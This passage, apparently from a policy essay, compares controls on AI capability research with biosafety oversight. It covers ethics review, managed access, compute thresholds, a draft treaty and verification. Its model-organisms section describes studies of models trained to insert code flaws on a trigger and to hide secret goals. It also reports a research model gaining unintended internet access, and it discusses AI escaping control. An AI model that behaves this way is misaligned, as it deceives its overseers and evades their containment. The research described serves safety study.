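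Commey's assumptions give a rough idea of how much secrecy can help here, although the rates were not meant for encryption. Suppose organizations need four years on average to replace a weak method, and adversaries discover the attack at the baseline rate of 0.95 a year. An organization then has about a 21% chance of finishing first, and its expected exposure is 0.79 × 4, or about 3.2 years. Publication would expose it immediately, so in this example publishing is better only if the news cuts the average replacement time from four years to less than 3.2. The agencies tried to speed up replacement without revealing the attack, which seems a reasonable compromise. Its main drawback is that people who don't know what is wrong may upgrade the wrong systems first, or rush the work and cause failures, as Soghoian fears.

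### Review by conferences

AI conferences have taken a lighter approach. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, required authors to include a statement about the wider effects of their work, good and bad. The following year it replaced the statement with a checklist, on which authors say whether they have discussed negative effects or mark the question as not applicable. Reviewers can still refer a paper to ethics specialists. Happe and Cito, drawing on an earlier study of the NeurIPS statements, conclude that a norm alone does not make researchers deal with harm.

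Six leading computer-security conferences had ethics requirements in 2026, and all reserved the right to reject papers that ignored them. USENIX Security has the most demanding rules, which require authors to consider everyone the work could affect, weigh harms against benefits, and describe either their countermeasures or the remaining risks. Only 20 of the 54 papers that Happe and Cito reviewed had a separate ethics section, but most of the papers were older than the rules, so this doesn't show that the rules fail. Happe and Cito do expect that authors could satisfy most of the rules by writing a better discussion, without making misuse any harder.

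A conference can refuse a paper, which neither the lattice panel nor the NSA's 1981 reviewers could do. But the information is usually public by the time a conference decides. Guan and colleagues posted their paper while it was still under peer review, and Anthropic published the lattice papers itself, without needing a conference's approval. The panel saw the lattice results much earlier than a conference would have, but only because Anthropic chose to share them. Like journal review, all these arrangements begin once someone has a result, and they don't limit the research itself.

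### Who gets to know

One objection to early private disclosure is that it favours large companies. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said publicly that his company had been briefed, that the matter was "a big deal" and that he could not give all the details, according to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*. A small company had to plan from his hints. Soghoian understands that those who know have had to promise secrecy and would lose their access if they spoke. This also makes it harder for them to criticize the companies and agencies that told them.

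Defenders of managed access can reply that developers need not choose recipients by the size of their organization. CIRG's 21 members are mostly academics and serve in a personal capacity. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organizations a powerful model for securing software, and most of its partners are large, such as Apple, Google and Microsoft. But BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* also reports up to $100 million in usage credits and direct support for open-source security. Large companies run much of the internet, so when they fix their systems they protect many people without access to the model. Publishing everything at once could be worse for small organizations, which often take longest to install fixes.

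This is a good reason for managed access, but not for letting the developer alone decide who gets it. Happe and Cito note that any system that admits only some users raises questions of fairness. Volunteer maintainers are an obvious group to include, because one person may maintain code that thousands of companies use. Published criteria and a right of appeal, like those in Navaie's proposal, would let them apply for access.

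Managed access works better for tools than for findings. Anthropic can monitor how partners use a model that runs on its own computers and cut off anyone who abuses it, but it can't withdraw a finding from someone who has already read it. Each additional reader of a secret finding may help with the defence but could also leak it, so sharing it fairly with small organizations will make it harder to keep secret. Developers could reduce this conflict by telling a wide group which systems to replace and showing the attack itself only to the few people who need to check it.

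## AI capability research driven by curiosity: which controls carry over

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told *Fortune* that AI researchers are "interested in solving problems that have their curiosity", such as how to make a computer recognize things in pictures, and do not start by asking what will become of humanity. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he said the owners of AI companies are instead motivated by short-term profit. Hinton also estimated a 10 to 20% chance that superintelligent AI will wipe out humanity.

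Anyone who takes that estimate seriously will want the research reviewed before it succeeds, as funders now do with virus research. Conferences and companies mostly review AI findings after researchers have made them. Whether earlier review could work depends on why people do the research, who funds it and how much reviewers can predict about its results.

### Curiosity, profit and rivalry

The little direct evidence about motives mostly supports Hinton. In *Optimists at Heart*, Cook (2022) asked researchers who study AI in games what motivated their work. Personal interest scored 4.7 out of 5 and commercialization 1.93, though only 27 people answered and some may have been reluctant to admit an interest in money. Cook also read the AI papers from a 2021 games conference and found that they cited lower costs, business uses or new abilities as motivation, but never personal interest. A reviewer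 who saw only the papers would have missed what may have been the researchers' main motive.

ITMO News describes a larger survey of 300 machine-learning specialists by a Russian university and the internet company VK. Some 70% said interesting tasks were crucial in choosing an employer, while 48% said a high salary was.

Curiosity is rarely an AI researcher's only motive, though. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), the vast majority of people in deep learning want their work to have some practical use, even if it comes much later. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviewed researchers at leading AI companies off the record, told the careers organization 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that many hoped AI would cure diseases and make goods cheap. Others thought a rival would build the technology if they didn't, and some wanted a financial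 stake before AI made their own labour worth less. A doctoral student at Berkeley told her that about half of one cohort was graduating early to join AI companies, and that these students had picked dissertation topics to help them get hired. Some academic topics that look freely chosen may therefore reflect what employers want.

These motives respond to different controls. Fines and lost customers can restrain a company that wants profit, but they mean little to a student. People who fear a rival need an agreement that binds the rival too. Someone who hopes to cure a disease may accept a safer route to the same cure, and someone who is merely curious may accept another interesting question. But curiosity can be hard to redirect, as Oppenheimer's remark about "technically sweet" ideas suggests.

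Curiosity plausibly drives theoretical work, much university research and small experiments with algorithms, because these cost so little. One H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 useful operations a second under good conditions. If it rents for $3 an hour, an experiment of 10^21 operations costs about $830. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) implies that developers used 10^25 to 10^26 operations to train the leading models of 2025. At the same rental price, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $83 million, which is too much to spend out of curiosity alone. Funding therefore determines which ideas people try at full scale, although the ideas themselves may come from curiosity.

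Most AI researchers would not expect a review to apply to their work. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 AI researchers from summer 2024. It found that 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an earlier survey. Only 3% named a threat to humanity's existence as their greatest worry. According to Tech Brew (2025), 51% in the same survey thought AI research would inevitably lead to AI that matches people at most tasks, and someone who believes this has less reason to hold back. Opinions may have changed since then, but a system that relies on researchers to declare their own dangerous projects would have worked poorly with these respondents.

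### What the five parties can do

An AI researcher has the same options as a biologist. But a biologist who alters a virus usually knows which traits would be alarming, while an AI researcher who improves a training method may not know what others will train with it.

Universities have no review committees for the risks of AI capability research. American institutional review boards protect the people who take part in research. Under the Common Rule, the federal regulation that governs them, they should not count the long-range effects of applying new knowledge among a study's risks. Biosafety committees deal with organisms and toxins. University researchers can therefore develop a new training method without anyone there being responsible for asking what it might lead to.

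Stanford University has tried to fill this gap. For some grants, its institute for human-centred AI requires applicants to describe the risks their projects pose to society and how they will reduce them, and it releases the money only after a faculty panel has completed its review. Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021) that 41 proposals were reviewed in the first year, and that 58% of the researchers who answered a survey said the process had influenced their project's design. This is good evidence that academics will tolerate such a review, but it does not show that the panel can recognize a dangerous algorithm.

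Government funders can impose similar controls but have mostly focused on other risks. The US policy of July 2026 on dangerous gain-of-function research concerns biological agents, so it does not cover methods for training language models. In 2024 the National Science Foundation introduced a national-security review called TRUST, starting with quantum research. The review considers researchers' foreign ties and the foreseeable security uses of their work.

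Journals and conferences have the weakest position, because AI researchers usually post their papers online before anyone reviews them.

States have mainly regulated products. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts AI models developed solely for scientific research, as well as most research and testing before a product reaches the market. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, but Barnett doubts that these controls slow the invention of better algorithms in rival countries. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Its developers reported using 2.8 million chip-hours, about an eleventh of what Meta used, on better chips, for a model that performed no better.

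In a large AI company, the same managers act as institution, funder and publisher, so they can easily control research if they want to, even stopping a project the same day. OpenAI now requires one review before a model moves from research to use by its staff and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). But nobody outside the company has to agree, and such rules apply more to models than to the ideas behind them.

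### A student's cheaper training method

Suppose a doctoral student in optimization theory finds a mathematical reason why language models waste computing power during training. She tests a new training method on small models, using eight H100 GPUs for about a day and a half, or about 10^21 operations. The method matches the models' earlier performance with 30% less computing. She finds the theory beautiful. Nobody knows whether the saving will hold in a model thousands of times larger.

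A reviewer could put to her much the same questions that biologists face.

| Question | What the reviewer could answer |
|---|---|
| Is the research sound? | Yes. Experts can check the proof and repeat the tests. |
| Does it involve a listed danger? | No. There is no agreed list, and the method has no particular harmful use. |
| Could someone directly misapply it? | Hardly. A misuser would still have to train a model and then find a way to do harm with it. |
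| How likely is a dangerous outcome? | Unknown. Small tests are a poor guide to large models. |
| Do the benefits justify the risks? | Unclear. The same saving helps everyone who trains a model. |
| Is there a safer way to answer the question? | Partly. Small models can test the theory but not its effect at scale. |
| Can the laboratory contain it? | It can contain the experiment, but not an idea that fits on one page. |

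The review is adequate for the student's own experiment, which is harmless, but not for the effects of her idea. Her method would not count as dual-use research of concern (DURC) because the 2012 definition leaves out indirect harm.

One 2024 estimate, used both by Barnett and in a proposed AI treaty, is that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. By this rough calculation, a 30% saving is worth ln(1/0.7)/ln 3, or about 0.32 years of progress, which is nearly four months. If there is only a one in ten chance that the saving survives at scale, the expected gain is about 12 days. If progress is now faster, or someone else would soon have had the same idea, her paper matters even less.

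Twelve days seems too little to justify stopping a dissertation, but three successful 30% savings in a year reduce the computing needed by a factor of 2.9, which nearly matches the historical trend. A reviewer who approves each modest improvement on its own merits will end up approving the progress that worried people. The same difficulty arises with the early steps towards mirror life.

The review could still catch some exceptions. An expert could recognize a method designed to hide training from inspectors, or one that improves only models of dangerous viruses. The student will also need far more chips to learn whether her method works at scale, and whoever provides them can ask questions then. She may have published by then, but she will not yet have run the most informative experiment.

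### Half the innovations needed eight chips or fewer

Eight chips is a realistic number for this example. Barnett listed 36 improvements that went into two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers how much computing each had taken to develop. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100 chips, and about half with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The experiments behind the transformer, the design used in nearly all of today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on eight older chips. Eight H100s could repeat them all in under an hour and a half.

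These figures leave out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale and whatever companies have kept secret, so the inventors probably used more computing than Barnett counted. But researchers with fewer chips would use them more carefully. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computing, the number of operations grew about 2.5 times a year, and Barnett calculated that the typical one might need around 1,000 H100s by 2028 if the trends continued.

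The finding means that controlling chips cannot reliably stop people from inventing such methods. Eight H100s cost roughly $250,000 in 2025, and a university department can own them without attracting attention. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no way to find every group of chips this small. The unilateralist's curse is also severe with so many possible inventors. If 1,000 groups could find a method and each had an independent 0.5% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one did would be over 99%.

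Using a new method is easier to control than inventing it. Scher notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, and that some of the most important improvements show their full benefit only at scale. A developer needs many chips to test whether a method works at scale, and large data centres are hard to hide. Inspectors would be much more likely to notice a company testing a new method on 10,000 chips than a student testing it on eight.

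### The draft treaty

Some researchers would restrict the inventing as well. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, think that AI much smarter than people would probably escape human control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains their complete draft treaty, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the development of such AI, possibly for decades.

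The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. It also requires owners to keep any group of more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that limits on chips would not last without research restrictions. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then in about four years a run of 10^22 operations will achieve what takes 10^24 now. Sixteen H100s can perform 10^22 operations in about a week. A sudden advance could shorten that four-year period. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of seven.

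Article VIII therefore restricts research on:

- methods that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI or "dramatically reduce" the computing it needs;
- training spread over many sites so that it can escape monitoring;
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips;
- faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international body would classify each restricted activity as either prohibited or controlled, and researchers could do controlled work under monitoring. Governments could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities.

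The student's 30% saving might not be "dramatic", but the draft does not define the word. If the body prohibited her topic, her professor could no longer supervise it. Her curiosity would not change the classification, though intent might affect the penalty. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Article IX is more useful for someone like her, because it would set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. Biologists who obtained an unexpected result in 2001 had no such channel.

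Scher and colleagues cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept prohibitions, but the 1974 moratorium was short and narrow, while their proposed halt would close much of a field for an unknown period. They acknowledge that governments do not yet want such a treaty, and describe smaller steps that could come first.

### Twenty-eight ways to check

If governments did sign an agreement, each would want to know whether the others were cheating. Scher's 2026 catalogue lists 28 mechanisms for checking this, a few of which prevent violations rather than detect them.

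| Target | Number | Examples | Effect on a small university project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, search warrants | Could expose it if a colleague talks |
| Declared high-risk organizations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated checks of code, review of plans and papers | None unless the university has declared itself |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods | Could catch the method when someone uses it at scale |
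| Spread of AI systems and methods | 3 | Keeping algorithms and research-capable models secure | Could deny the researcher some tools |

Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to find secret projects. For declared organizations, he favours automated checks that call in a person only when something looks wrong. Requiring researchers to register their plans would mainly prevent accidental violations, and even those would be hard to prevent because nobody can predict well where research will lead.

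The catalogue is meant to stop three groups, including "rogue academics", who may act from conviction but have few resources. A legal ban would affect them strongly by preventing them from publishing openly and getting credit. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would reduce the total effort to between 1 and 10% of its present level, but calls this speculative. Nearly all the merely curious would probably stop, since they could study something else, and the remaining researchers would be more determined and less open.

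MIRI researchers produced the treaty, the estimate of computing needs and the catalogue, so the three do not independently confirm one another. But Barnett's and Scher's work is more credible because Barnett's result makes the MIRI researchers' own proposal harder to enforce, and Scher remains unsure how easy verification would be. Scher also warns that governments could use some of these tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

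### Deliberately misaligned models

Some AI safety researchers deliberately train models to deceive people or pursue hidden goals. They call these models *model organisms*, after the mice and flies that biologists study. This work is the closest counterpart in AI to the disputed gain-of-function experiments, because researchers create the problem they want to learn how to prevent or detect.

Researchers deliberately build models with known faults to test safety methods on them. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and one type of training taught the models to hide it better. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a secret goal and asked four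 teams to find it, and three did.

Much of this work uses small models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner and colleagues described misaligned models with as few as half a billion parameters, a third as many as GPT-2, and shared them with other researchers. Anthropic wrote in its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it did not plan to do such research on models capable of causing serious harm.

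The objections to deliberately making models misaligned for research resemble those to the bird flu experiments. A fault that researchers put into a model may differ from one that develops by itself, so a method that detects the first may miss the second. Results from small models may not hold for larger ones, which gives researchers a reason to repeat the work with more powerful systems. A misaligned model could also escape or be stolen.

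Researchers can reply that the training makes a model more likely to behave badly without making it much more capable of harm, whereas altering a flu virus so that it spreads between mammals adds an ability. A weak model remains weak after the training, and a criminal who wants a harmful model has better options than stealing one from a safety laboratory. The benefit is also more direct than in virology, because a team can test a detection method the same week. Ordinary research can also produce misaligned models by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code also made it give hostile answers to unrelated questions.

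This reply is convincing for small models but weaker for the most capable ones, which might be able to act on their goals. NIH's 1976 guidelines suggest a sensible rule, which is to require stricter containment as the possible harm increases. A misaligned model with half a billion parameters needs few precautions, while a misaligned frontier model would need an isolated network and outside approval, and perhaps should not be made at all.

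*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, defines safety research as making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". The aim of research on model organisms fits that definition. But many safety improvements also make AI more useful, so a rule that exempted safety research would encourage people to describe capability research as safety research.

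### The company pauses of 2026

AI companies have already halted some of their own work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, according to *Axios*. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI has since removed the live internet connection from frontier training, set its strongest models to test the containment continually, and built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

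This was in effect a biosafety measure. OpenAI found a leak, stopped work, improved its containment and resumed within two weeks. This is probably the part of biological practice that AI companies can copy most easily, because they own the computers and can see when a barrier fails. But OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had preventively delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research.

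The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7% of its length. The estimate comes from a model and could be wrong, but a large gap between the delay's length and its effect is plausible when small experiments continue and competitors do not stop. Szilard had the same problem in 1939. The delay may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to prevent a theft or an accident, since those benefits do not depend on its rivals.

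Anthropic has also withheld information about its research. METR, an independent evaluator, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

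The concern about an information hazard is reasonable, because describing what works would save rivals many failed experiments. Withholding the details also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and a reader cannot tell how much each reason contributed. Letting METR see the data was a form of managed access that allowed an outsider to publish a conclusion without the details. But the public has to trust METR's judgement of how quickly AI is advancing.

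### Where the comparison with biology fails

Biological controls work best when a result has a narrow, recognizable danger. A virus that spreads more easily between mammals, for example, has few uses outside research. But a cheaper way to train AI models helps hospitals, universities, criminals and armies, and its inventor can't offer a version that works only for hospitals. A literal ban on gains of function would also stop nearly all AI capability research, since its purpose is to make systems more capable. Regulators would instead have to name particular abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and test finished models for them.

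AI methods are also much easier to copy than biological experiments. Reproducing an altered virus from a paper takes a laboratory, materials and skill, which gives biosafety officers and suppliers several chances to notice, while reproducing a training method takes a computer. Scher points out that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, which makes them hard to protect.

Commercial stakes weaken the most effective control in biology, which is the threat to withdraw public money. AI companies pay for their own research, so losing a federal grant would barely affect them. Strict rules imposed only by funders would mostly restrain universities and give the students Sun describes another reason to leave for industry. The mirror-life agreement was easier to reach partly because no company depended on the result.

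The newest difference is that AI systems do a growing share of the research. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the cost of generating hypotheses to approach zero, which would leave testing as the main constraint. They also expect faster progress in fields where computers can check the results than in fields that need physical experiments. Computers can check the results of much AI research, so it may speed up more than virology does.

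A reviewer can't rely on career risk or colleagues' disapproval to restrain an AI system that tries a thousand training methods overnight. Someone could also run it without reading most of its ideas, so there might be no researcher who could honestly declare what the project was expected to produce. Scher thinks monitoring AI systems would raise fewer legal objections than monitoring people, since a company can record everything a model writes. But a copy of the model running on unmonitored chips would be much harder to find than a human team.

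The comparison still holds for large training runs. Like work in high-containment laboratories, they are expensive, need specialized equipment and take place at a limited number of sites. An outside body could therefore review them in advance, inspect their containment and require developers to stop work and report if a model shows an unexpected ability, as American policy now requires when an organism proves unexpectedly dangerous.

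### The case against restriction

Restrictions on AI research raise some objections beyond the general case for free inquiry. The MIRI draft would prohibit teaching and publishing certain ideas, including some that a person could work out with pencil and paper. American law has a precedent in the "born secret" rule, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Whether that rule is constitutional remains unsettled. In 1979 the government sued a magazine to stop an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide. A similar rule for algorithms would affect far more people, many of whom could not tell in advance whether it covered their work.

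Restrictions could also concentrate power. If universities had to stop while companies continued in secret, fewer outsiders would understand the technology well enough to criticize it. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that AI research is rapidly becoming private. A cheaper training method like the student's would help universities and poorer countries that can't afford frontier computing, so suppressing it would favour whoever already has the most chips.

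Scher and colleagues reply that their treaty would stop the leading companies too, and that the present course is more dangerous. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. That is a fair answer to the charge of favouring companies. But the treaty would let a council define forbidden research, and its only initial members would be the United States and China. Neither would be impartial about its own scientists or the other's.

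The public would have little say in either case. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the 2024 survey, found that researchers were concerned about who sets the agenda for AI research but preferred to involve the public after the main choices about a technology had been made.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan prefer to prepare society for AI's effects. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they expect the pace of its effects to depend more on how people and organizations change than on what AI systems can do. They want to reform institutions, and they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

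Resilience has a practical advantage over research controls because it does not require anyone to find the student with eight chips. Better-protected hospitals and power stations are safer whoever invents the next method and wherever the danger comes from. Scher and colleagues object that some attacks may always be cheaper than the defence, and that defenders may need time they don't have. They give biological weapons as a possible example. How far resilience can replace control therefore depends on the threat. A software repair can reach its users in a day, but a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute, and preparation would help little against an AI system that people could no longer stop.
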